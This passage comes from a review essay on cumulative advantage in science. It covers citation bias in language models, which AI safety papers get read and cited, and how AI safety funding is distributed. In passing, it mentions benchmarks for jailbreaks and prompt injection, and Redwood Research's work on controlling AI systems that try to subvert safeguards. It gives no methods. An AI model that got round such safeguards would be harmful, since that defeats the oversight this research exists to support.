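Newer models show a similar preference, although its size depends on what their citations are compared with. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the real references from ten models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for their fields. That comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people, because human authors also cite well-known papers more than typical ones. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), six models filled in missing citations in papers on language processing, and chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones the human authors had chosen. The models favoured famous papers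 most when the missing citation supported a claim.

*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) comes closer than these tests to isolating the effect of an author's identity, because it varies the gender of the authors in a list of candidate papers. GPT-4o chose too many papers by men even when men were the minority, while Anthropic's Claude models mostly favoured whichever gender was more common in the list. Telling the models to avoid bias helped only slightly.

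### What search tools can reach

Models that look up their sources are much less likely to invent them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit of 1,814 references from one such system, none of which was invented. But these systems can use only papers they can access. In the same project, AI agents chose research problems from the literature they had collected, so papers outside that collection did not influence their work.

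Language models that choose citations may give an advantage to papers that anyone can read for free. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) cites a finding by Lau and Golder that AI tools limited to free papers found 39.5 percent of the relevant literature, compared with 94.5 percent for traditional searches. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven AI research agents looked for experimental papers from before 2005 on how a heart protein binds calcium. The best agent missed about half of the references that experts had collected, and 63 percent of the real papers the agents cited were free to read. Paywalls may have contributed to the missed references, but the 63 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the experts' references were free.

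Fame and access could also jointly affect which papers models cite. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Poe and Dryer noticed that AI-written reviews cited a few foundational papers from the 1980s and early 1990s and some from after 2023, but little in between. They attributed the gap to publishers' paywalls. But many older papers are also behind paywalls, so models may cite the foundational ones mainly because later texts discuss them.

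Different models may find different papers. Jain and colleagues, cited in the same work, found that each of five models located between 4 and 48 percent of the articles that the five located in total. Models could therefore agree closely when choosing from the same list, as in the experiment with 120 papers, but still cite different work when their searches produce different lists.

Records from tools in everyday use could help, but the available ones lack important details. The Allen Institute for AI publishes a list of the papers that its research assistant, Asta, cites most often. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) points out that the list does not link citations to users' questions on particular topics. A paper could rank highly because Asta favours it or because many people asked about its subject.

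### Scientists who use AI

AI could also narrow science by changing what people study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, of which about 311,000 used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not.

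As a group, however, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place papers in a space according to their content and measured how much of that space equal-sized samples covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 percent less than the non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Citations were more unequal among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for non-AI papers.

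The narrowing seems to have come mainly from the availability of data, since AI is easiest to use where data is plentiful. A topic's popularity and funding had almost no relationship with how much its researchers used AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports, more favourably, that papers using AI tended to be both more novel and more cited, although this depended on how researchers used it. Both findings could be true, because many papers can each contain something new while staying within the same few areas.

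More capable or better-funded scientists may simply be more likely to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues still found the advantages when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they do not claim to have fully established cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data was conventional machine learning that scientists used to analyse results, so the study provides little evidence about models that recommend references.

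### Published reference lists

The best evidence from real reference lists points in the opposite direction from the laboratory tests. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) used the wording of abstracts from 2.1 million preprints to estimate when researchers had started writing with language models. Researchers who had started went on to cite work that was about four months newer and had 2.34 percent less citation impact than the work cited by similar researchers who had not. They were also 11.9 percent more likely to cite books.

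Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar change in reading after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. People who reached a large preprint server through Bing began to open newer and less-cited papers, compared with those who came from Google. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that health informatics papers written with AI help had longer reference lists covering more varied topics. Papers that cite a wider range of topics do not necessarily cite less famous work, though.

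These results do not refute the laboratory tests. Both studies of reference lists would count an author who used a model only to improve her English as a user, but probably not one who used it only to find papers. Kusumegi and colleagues' data also end in June 2024, before AI tools that run long literature searches became available. People who check a model's suggestions may reject the obvious ones, or use the time they save on writing to read more widely.

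None of the studies shows which references in a published paper came from a model, or whether models have made citations across a field more concentrated. To find out, researchers could randomly give some authors access to a search tool, record its suggestions, and compare them with the reference lists published by authors with and without access.

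## Which AI safety research is seen and cited

AI safety researchers have to choose what to read, because the field now produces far more papers than anyone can follow. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers at AI conferences in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Preprints add many more. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put the number of papers on language model safety at nearly 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT's release, although its definition was probably much looser. Merton argued that readers with too many papers to follow use authors' names to help decide what to read.

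### How safety papers reach readers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. New work often appears first as a preprint or blog post, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers as well as from conferences. Readers get different information about a piece of work before they start reading, depending on where it appears.

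| Route | What readers usually see first |
|---|---|
| Conference proceedings | The title and authors' names, and the fact that reviewers accepted the paper |
| arXiv | The title and authors' names, above the abstract |
| Company research page | The company's name, often before the authors' names |
| Alignment Forum and LessWrong | The title, the author's username and the number of votes |
| Social media | The name of the person sharing the paper, and the number of likes and reposts |

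Many safety researchers post their work on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites. Other users vote on the posts, and posts with many votes stay prominent for longer. The votes may reflect quality, but early votes can also attract more votes. In an experiment on another website, a randomly assigned positive first vote led to more positive votes. Nobody seems to have run that experiment on AI safety posts, so it is unclear how much early votes matter there.

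Readers can see an author's employer most easily on a company's own page. On arXiv, they usually have to open the paper to find it, unless they already know the authors. Forum users may know a username well without knowing where its owner works. A famous employer could therefore help a paper in one of these places and make little difference in another.

### Separate groups of collaborators

An author can be famous among safety researchers and almost unknown to people who study AI ethics, including fairness and accountability. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often the two groups work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

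Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, compared with about 50 percent if authors had paired up at random. However, their separate figures for the two groups (73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics) are consistent with 83.1 percent overall only if the calculation leaves out authors who had worked on both subjects. Those authors made up 51 percent of the network, so the two fields overlap more than the 83.1 percent figure suggests.

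Roytburg and Miller state in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics, but their detailed results are about authors. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and 88.1 percent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, which would happen even without a divide between the fields.

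The better evidence for a divide is that only 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer links, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

Co-authorship does not show who reads or cites whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer to measuring this by having a language model rate how much each of 3,536 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field. They classified 95.4 percent of all the papers in their study as disengaged. Passing citations counted for little on their scale, so this figure does not show how often the two groups cite each other. If they rarely do, a well-known safety researcher would gain extra citations mainly from other safety researchers, and a test for a Matthew effect should look at each group separately.

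### Papers from large companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies with 795 from six leading American universities, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The three companies' lead came mainly from research on alignment and on testing models before release, while university research on ethics and bias was cited more than the companies' work on those topics.

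Strauss and colleagues reported average citations only for generative AI research as a whole, of which safety was a small part. They used fractional counting by institution.

| Institution | Papers | Average citations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 22 |

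Working for a large company does not guarantee attention. Microsoft's average of 32 was close to the highest university average, the University of Washington's 30.

The averages also depend on a few heavily cited papers. OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations, but the data included only an earlier version with no citations recorded. Counting those citations would have raised OpenAI's average from 278 to about 480. OpenAlex, the citation database behind much of the study, contained no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues collected those from the company's website.

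After adjusting for topic, they estimated that a university paper had at most a 2 percent chance of being among the most-cited 1 percent, compared with around 9 percent for a company paper. The 9 percent figure can apply only to some topics, because even if companies had written every paper in the top 1 percent, fewer than 5 percent of their papers would have been in it. The estimates also did not adjust for publication year or the authors' earlier success. Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, so its papers may have had more time to collect citations.

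If readers concentrate on company papers, they may also pay less attention to subjects that companies neglect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. None was specifically about risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

### Well-known authors

Chu and colleagues examined whether well-known authors receive more citations for the same kind of work. They looked at 31 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests for AI models, on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). They measured prominence by the h-index of each benchmark's best-known author. An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least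 20 citations each.

The rank correlation between this h-index and the citations a benchmark received per day was 0.71. If we picked two benchmarks at random, the one whose author had the higher h-index would have gained citations faster about three times out of four. The benchmarks' own success is unlikely to explain this, because one popular paper can raise its author's h-index by at most one.

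Prominent authors' benchmarks did not have significantly better code, and only 39 percent of all the benchmarks ran without changes. Chu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate a Matthew effect, in which fame itself attracts citations, from the effect of better work. Code is only one part of a benchmark, and they did not measure whether famous authors had written better test questions or chosen more important problems.

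Benchmarks with at least one author from a company were not cited significantly more than other benchmarks (p = 0.834). This seems to conflict with the results for large companies, but this comparison included companies of any size, and a sample of 31 could easily miss a moderate difference. Company researchers may also have less of an advantage on benchmarks, because outsiders can often build one without a company's private data.

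### Accounts that share papers

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied machine-learning papers that AK and Aran Komatsuzaki shared with their large followings on X. Both regularly post about new preprints and don't focus on their own work. They shared half of the papers within a day of their release on arXiv, before anyone could have judged them by their citations.

Weissburg and colleagues matched each shared paper with one that neither account had shared. The two papers came from the same year and the same conference or journal, covered similar topics, and had authors with similar records. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

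The two accounts may have been good at spotting papers that would become popular. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference reviewers' scores and found no significant difference between shared papers and their matches. However, only 939 of 7,222 pairs had scores, and reviewers' scores are a poor measure of quality. They also didn't match papers on authors' employers, so if the accounts tended to share papers from famous companies, some of the gap could come from the companies' names or resources.

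Weissburg and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of hidden differences in quality. They assumed that such differences would affect review scores and citations alike, and that sharing a paper would not affect its scores. Their estimates of how much sharing increased citations became smaller but stayed above zero. The second assumption may not hold, because the accounts often shared papers within hours of release and some reviewers may have seen the posts before scoring. The randomised trial of tweets about papers from 11 journals found no clear increase in citations, which is another reason to doubt that sharing explains the whole gap. None of these results is specific to AI safety.

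### Two papers on sparse autoencoders

In autumn 2023, two teams independently published papers on nearly the same method for studying what happens inside a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) came from small research organisations and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, while *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) came from Anthropic.

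Both teams wanted to solve the problem that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. In one small model, the same neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers suspected that models represent more features, or meaningful patterns, than they have neurons, and so spread each feature over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to recover these features. It takes the model's internal activity at one moment, a list of numbers $x$, and rebuilds it as closely as possible by adding together a few features from a large dictionary. If $c$ lists how strongly the autoencoder uses each feature and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

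$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

The first term measures the error in rebuilding $x$. The second adds up the strengths in $c$, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Number of authors | 5 | 24 |
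| Language model | Mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A model with one layer |
| Part of the model | Mainly the signal passed between layers | 512 neurons within the layer |
| Training examples | 5 million to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Size of dictionary | Twice the length of $x$ in the main comparison | 1 to 256 times the length of $x$ |

Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper 19 days earlier, too short a gap for Anthropic to have begun its project in response. Bricken and colleagues also credited Cunningham's team with investigating the method independently. Neither team can claim the whole idea, because both papers built on Anthropic's earlier research into how models pack many features into fewer neurons, and on a forum report by Lee Sharkey, one of Cunningham's co-authors, and two colleagues.

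The papers also made different contributions. Cunningham and colleagues tested the method on models with several layers and found features that were easier to interpret than those from other techniques. They had only mixed success with the neurons inside each layer, because many of the features learned there never became active. Bricken and colleagues focused on such neurons and repeatedly reset inactive features during training. They examined their results in more detail, but in a much simpler language model.

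Both papers reached readers by several routes. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues had a page on the website of the research group EleutherAI, a poster at a NeurIPS workshop and a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Anthropic announced its paper on its website the day after publication and explained it in a plain-language article, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*. The paper also appeared on LessWrong and came with an interactive tool for exploring the features.

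Databases may undercount citations to both papers. The ICLR version of the first paper lists Robert Huben's name first, so a database could record some of its citations separately under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). The Anthropic paper appeared on a website rather than at a conference, so some databases may omit it, as OpenAlex omitted the company's papers in Strauss and colleagues' study.

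Even exact citation counts would not show how much Anthropic's name mattered. If its paper had twice as many citations as the one by Cunningham and colleagues, the larger experiment, clearer presentation, publicity or company's reputation could explain the difference. If Cunningham and colleagues' paper had more, Anthropic's name might still have helped its own paper, but not enough to outweigh the other team's earlier start or conference publication. Anthropic's paper may also have brought the other paper new readers by citing it, so the two counts may not be independent.

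With many such pairs, researchers could compare cases where the company published first with cases where it published second, much as Hill and Stein did with proteins. They would still need to measure differences in quality and publicity. With only one pair, they can't separate the effects of publication order, quality and publicity.

### Why companies might attract more citations

One likely reason is that companies can do research that others cannot. They have records of how people use their models and where those models fail, which outsiders rarely see. They can also run larger experiments. In the sparse autoencoder case, however, neither team needed one of the most capable models available. Computing power may also have mattered less than the difference in training data suggests. Cunningham and colleagues could train on up to 50 million examples in less than an hour on one graphics processor.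 At that speed, 8 billion examples would take less than a week with a dictionary of the same size, although Anthropic trained 90 dictionaries, some far larger.

Companies may also publish better papers, because they hire strong researchers or hold back weaker work. Suppose a company and a university each produce ten papers, five that would receive 30 citations and five that would receive 10. If the university publishes all ten and the company only the five best, the company averages 30 citations per paper and the university 20, even though their research is equally good. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. This could raise its average, or lower it if the company holds back its most valuable findings.

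Publicity could bring readers to a paper whoever wrote it. Company papers also gain citations from the companies' products. Someone who uses ChatGPT in an experiment may cite OpenAI's paper on the training method behind it, as they would cite the source of any other tool. These citations would reflect OpenAI's success, but they would not mean that readers judged the paper more favourably because it came from OpenAI.

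If safety researchers thought better of the same paper because it came from Anthropic or OpenAI, this status effect would add to these advantages. In computer science, reviewers for the web-search conference who could see authors' names favoured papers from four large technology companies, although that experiment could not fully adjust for quality. No study appears to have isolated a status effect in AI safety.

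### How to test for a status effect

Researchers could test for a Matthew effect with a weekly email listing new safety papers. Everyone would receive the same titles and abstracts in the same order, but a random half would also see the authors' names and employers. If company papers were better or more useful, they should be more popular than other papers in both groups. If the names and employers attracted readers, the gap between company papers and others should be larger in the group that saw them.

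Suppose that readers who see no names open 24 percent of company papers and 20 percent of the others, while readers who see names open 30 and 18 percent. The gap is then 4 percentage points without names and 12 with them, so the estimated status effect is 8 points. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size, the experiment would need about 860 decisions in each of the four categories. If each email listed ten company papers and ten others, 86 readers in each half would provide that many decisions in a week. In practice the experiment would need more readers, because one person's choices tend to be similar and some readers would recognise the papers.

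Readers may open a paper without trusting or citing it, so a second experiment could have them rate a paper's methods and say whether they would cite it. The papers would be unpublished and written jointly by a company researcher and someone at a little-known institution. With both authors' consent, some readers would see only the company researcher's name and employer, and others only the co-author's, as in the experiment with the Nobel laureate and his junior colleague.

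To study actual citations, researchers could compare papers that people wrote before joining a leading AI company with similar papers by authors who did not move. Azoulay and colleagues made this kind of comparison for scientists who received Hughes appointments. Companies may hire people whose work is already becoming more influential, so the comparison would be more convincing if it included only papers whose citations had followed the same trend as those of the similar papers before the move. It would also be more convincing without citations from the new employer, since new colleagues may cite the work because they know it well.

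## Who funds AI safety research and who receives the money

A field can depend on one funder without having a Matthew effect. If a single foundation gave equal grants to 1,000 equally good researchers, funding would be concentrated by source but not by recipient. If 100 donors all gave to the same famous laboratory, the money would have many sources but one recipient. Merton's theory is about recipients, and unequal grants support it only if the researchers who get less do comparable work.

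### The main funders

The most complete list of philanthropic funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where people post projects for donors to support, so it is also one of the funders on its own list. On 1 November 2026 it gave these estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | No |
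| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | No |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | No |
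| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost $0 | $11 million | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10 million | Yes |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 72 percent of the total in 2025 and should give 54 percent in 2026. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient's share is falling even though its giving will more than double, partly because Manifund's forecast for 2026 includes a guess of $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without that money, Coefficient's share would be 62 percent. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising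 more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them.

The figures in other rows are rough too. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its causes, including animal welfare. Coefficient's $409 million includes a broader fund for catastrophic risks. Coefficient itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, which would make its share 69 percent.

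Some money appears in the table twice, because Coefficient funds BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Different rows can also include money from the same donor. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and planned to give about $5 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both sums to Coefficient's billion would raise the share only from 54 to 56 percent.

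The table's largest omission is spending by companies and governments. Manifund does not estimate what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers. It does describe several programmes for outside researchers:

- Nvidia has committed computing power that it values at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.
- Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has promised $5 million for safety research in the United States and Britain.
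- The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as philanthropic funders, so it is not purely government money.
- Two American government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which offers university-led projects about $1.5 million each for a year.

The sums cover different periods and partly overlap, so they do not add up to an annual total. If companies and governments spent another $1 billion in 2026, Coefficient's share of all funding would be 35 percent. Coefficient would still provide a much larger share of the money available to independent organisations, because companies spend most of their research budgets on their own staff.

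### Depending on one funder

When one organisation supplies most of the money, its mistakes can leave funding gaps across the whole field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Coefficient was slow to respond as improving AI systems made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was still catching up in 2025. Coefficient was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting such work independently.

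Coefficient also finds good projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, including some conservative groups working on AI policy. It estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient published this estimate while trying to attract donors, and nobody has checked it independently. But if it is roughly right, some strong projects lack money because they do not suit the field's main donor.

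Policy groups also have reason to want several funders because a group working on European policy may have more influence if its money is visibly European. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source. Such a limit can work like a matching scheme. If a group will take no more than half its money from Good Ventures, every dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Groups that already have other donors can therefore grow faster, while an unknown group with no other donors cannot benefit from the match.

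A dominant funder can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund, whose money came from people who had built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, quickly became an important source of AI safety funding in 2022. Some people left their jobs to start projects because they expected the funding to last. FTX went bankrupt that November. People in the field recall that funding fell back to about its earlier level while many more people were competing for it, so applicants had to meet a higher standard. There seems to be no reliable count of how many projects closed, but new groups with no other donors were presumably hit hardest.

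Something similar could happen if organisations expand now in expectation of money that never arrives. Funders expect large donations from shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody knows how much they will give or when. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) acknowledges this uncertainty but argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so funding them early will help them use later donations well.

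More independent funders would also make it more likely that a harmful project gets money. Suppose each funder has a 50 percent chance of funding an unusual but good project, and a 10 percent chance of funding a harmful one by mistake. With five funders deciding independently, the good project has a 97 percent chance of getting money from at least one, but the harmful project's chance rises to 41 percent. If the five funders always agreed, the chances would be 50 and 10 percent, the same as with one funder.

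AI safety funders are only partly independent of one another, because they often consult the same people. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and for Lightcone Commons in 2026. The head of the Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. An applicant therefore has fewer independent chances than the number of funders suggests.

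### Who receives the money

Some of Coefficient's recent grants are very large for the field. It approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to subvert safeguards, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. If all three grants count towards 2026, they come to about $300 million, or nearly 30 percent of a $1 billion total.

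BlueDot Impact, which began by running AI safety courses, makes much smaller grants. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, according to Manifund. Resolution's grant alone was 17 times that total. BlueDot's grants also vary widely in size. The 95 to people changing careers averaged about $59,000 and made up 62 percent of the total, while the other 1,181 averaged about $3,000. Some of these grants were for biosecurity.

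These figures exaggerate the inequality between individual researchers, because a grant to an organisation pays many people's salaries and computing costs for years. BlueDot also depends partly on Coefficient, which in 2025 awarded it $25.6 million over three years. In September 2026, Coefficient transferred its career-change programme to BlueDot. A dominant funder can still reach many small recipients by paying another organisation to find them.

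The best data on recipients comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists all 88 grants in that year's round by name and amount. The nine largest, about a tenth of the grants, made up 35 percent of the $34.33 million total. The smaller half of the grants made up 15 percent, and the Gini coefficient of grant sizes was 0.51.

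The top tenth of NIH grant winners received a similar share in 2015, 37 percent. But the NIH figure covers individual investigators, whereas most SFF grants go to organisations of very different sizes. Both figures leave out applicants who received nothing.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the whole field. Manifund has a downloadable database that could help. When *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, it covered more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients. However, it mixes published amounts with estimates and includes some grants for other causes. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, it lists individual grants for only 9 percent of the estimated total. If the missing grants are mostly small ones to little-known people, the database would make funding look more concentrated than it is.

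### The case for backing proven teams

Coefficient Giving wants its strongest grantees to expand and encourages them to ask for more money for computing and competitive salaries, though it does not think every organisation should grow. It believes AI could transform society within a few years, and a team that already works well can use new money sooner than one that has yet to hire anybody.

Coefficient also has limited staff. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grantmaking teams, so granting $1 billion in a year would require each person to give out about $23 million. If every grant were $50,000, each person would have to approve about 465 a year, or nearly two every working day. Larger grants require fewer approvals, and a team's record gives a grantmaker something to judge it by.

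A good record shows that a team used its earlier money well, but not that the next $10 million will achieve as much. Redwood and Epoch also had results to show partly because Coefficient had paid for the work, and someone equally able who had never had a grant would have less to show. Choosing the applicant with the stronger record would then be reasonable for each grant but would still produce cumulative advantage.

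To settle the matter, a funder would have to compare what the last million dollars achieved at a large grantee with what roughly 33 grants of $30,000 achieved elsewhere. Coefficient's account contains no such comparison. The organization says staff time is the main limit on its impact, which suggests that it passes up some small grants because they take too long to assess, rather than because they are poor value.

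### How funders find applicants

The six funders in Manifund's table that take general applications expect to give $142 million in 2026, 8 percent of the total. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis mostly look for projects themselves, and Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes applications, but its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* also describes an Initiative Committee, created in 2024, that makes grants without them.

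The 8 percent figure understates how open the field is, because Coefficient invites applications for particular kinds of work. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with initial funding of $200,000 to $2 million and much more for those that grow. Manifund does not say how much of Coefficient's money goes to people who applied through these calls.

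Funders who look for grantees themselves can find good people who would never have applied, but they are more likely to think of people they already know or whose work they have read. For example, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety only 12 days after its first conversation about the idea. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medal is good evidence that he is an outstanding mathematician and can probably attract others. It also makes a quick decision easier to defend, and an equally able mathematician without the medal might have waited longer for an answer.

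Open calls had become rarer before 2026. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund had paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million and accepted 37.4 percent of applications during the period covered. The fund made only 20 grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026, when the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. BlueDot has since filled part of the gap with small grants that take about 15 minutes to apply for.

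### From a first grant to a second

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) nearly requires a first grant for entry to its main round. About 40 Speculators, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, can make quick Speculation Grants, and an applicant who receives one is guaranteed a place in the next round. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, more than 95 percent of the applications that reached evaluation in past rounds had received one. An evaluator can add an application directly, but this is rare. An unknown applicant therefore needs to convince only one Speculator, which may be easier than convincing a committee. If no Speculator is convinced, the main evaluators will probably never consider the application.

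The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave 61 percent of its 2025 grant money to groups that also appear in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), counting groups that had changed their names. These groups received 34 of the 88 grants, averaging about $618,000 each, while the other grants averaged about $247,000. Seven of the nine largest grants went to groups from the 2024 list.

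The 2024 grants did not necessarily cause the later ones. Returning groups may have been better, or large enough to need more money. Some of the "new" recipients, such as the RAND Corporation, were also well established. The groups that did best in 2024 did not simply increase their lead.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |
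| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $565,000 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $289,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |

The first four groups in the table had the largest grants in 2024, and each received less in 2025 even though the total rose by 81 percent. If cumulative advantage held strictly, the largest recipients should have gained the most. Evaluators change from year to year, and a group that has found other donors may need less.

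A small early grant may also help someone attract larger funders. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes several cases where this seems to have happened. In August 2023, four people distributing money through Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. SFF funded Timaeus in 2024 and 2025, and Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million. Neuronpedia, which makes tools for studying the inside of AI models, started with $2,500 and later received money from four other funders. The China-focused publication ChinaTalk received $38,000 when it was a part-time operation and now has five full-time staff.

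Manifund valued the Timaeus grant as if it had bought shares in a company. It calculated that the $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all such grants. This is a risky way to judge a grant because it measures success by what later funders paid. The high value is deserved if they backed Timaeus because it did good research, but if they were impressed mainly because others had already backed it, Manifund would be getting credit for having started a Matthew effect.

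Manifund chose these cases because they succeeded. To show what the first grants achieved, it would also need to follow similar applicants who did not receive a grant. Some of them might have found money elsewhere a few months later.

### Letting evaluators disagree

SFF uses a method called the S-process, which keeps evaluators' opinions separate instead of combining them into one score. It works as follows:

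1. Each evaluator estimates how much good the first dollar would do for each applicant, and how quickly further dollars would become less useful.
2. The evaluators discuss the applications and change their estimates if they wish.
3. The funder makes similar estimates for the evaluators, deciding how much money to entrust to each before preferring to trust another.
4. Software uses all these estimates to simulate where the money would go, and the funder can then adjust the result.

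Suppose an evaluator has $200,000 to distribute. She values the first dollar to project A at 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $200,000. She values the first dollar to project B at 6 points, and the value falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The software gives the first $80,000 to A, because until then another dollar does more good there. It then divides the rest so that the next dollar is always worth the same in both projects. A ends up with about $114,000 and B with about $86,000.

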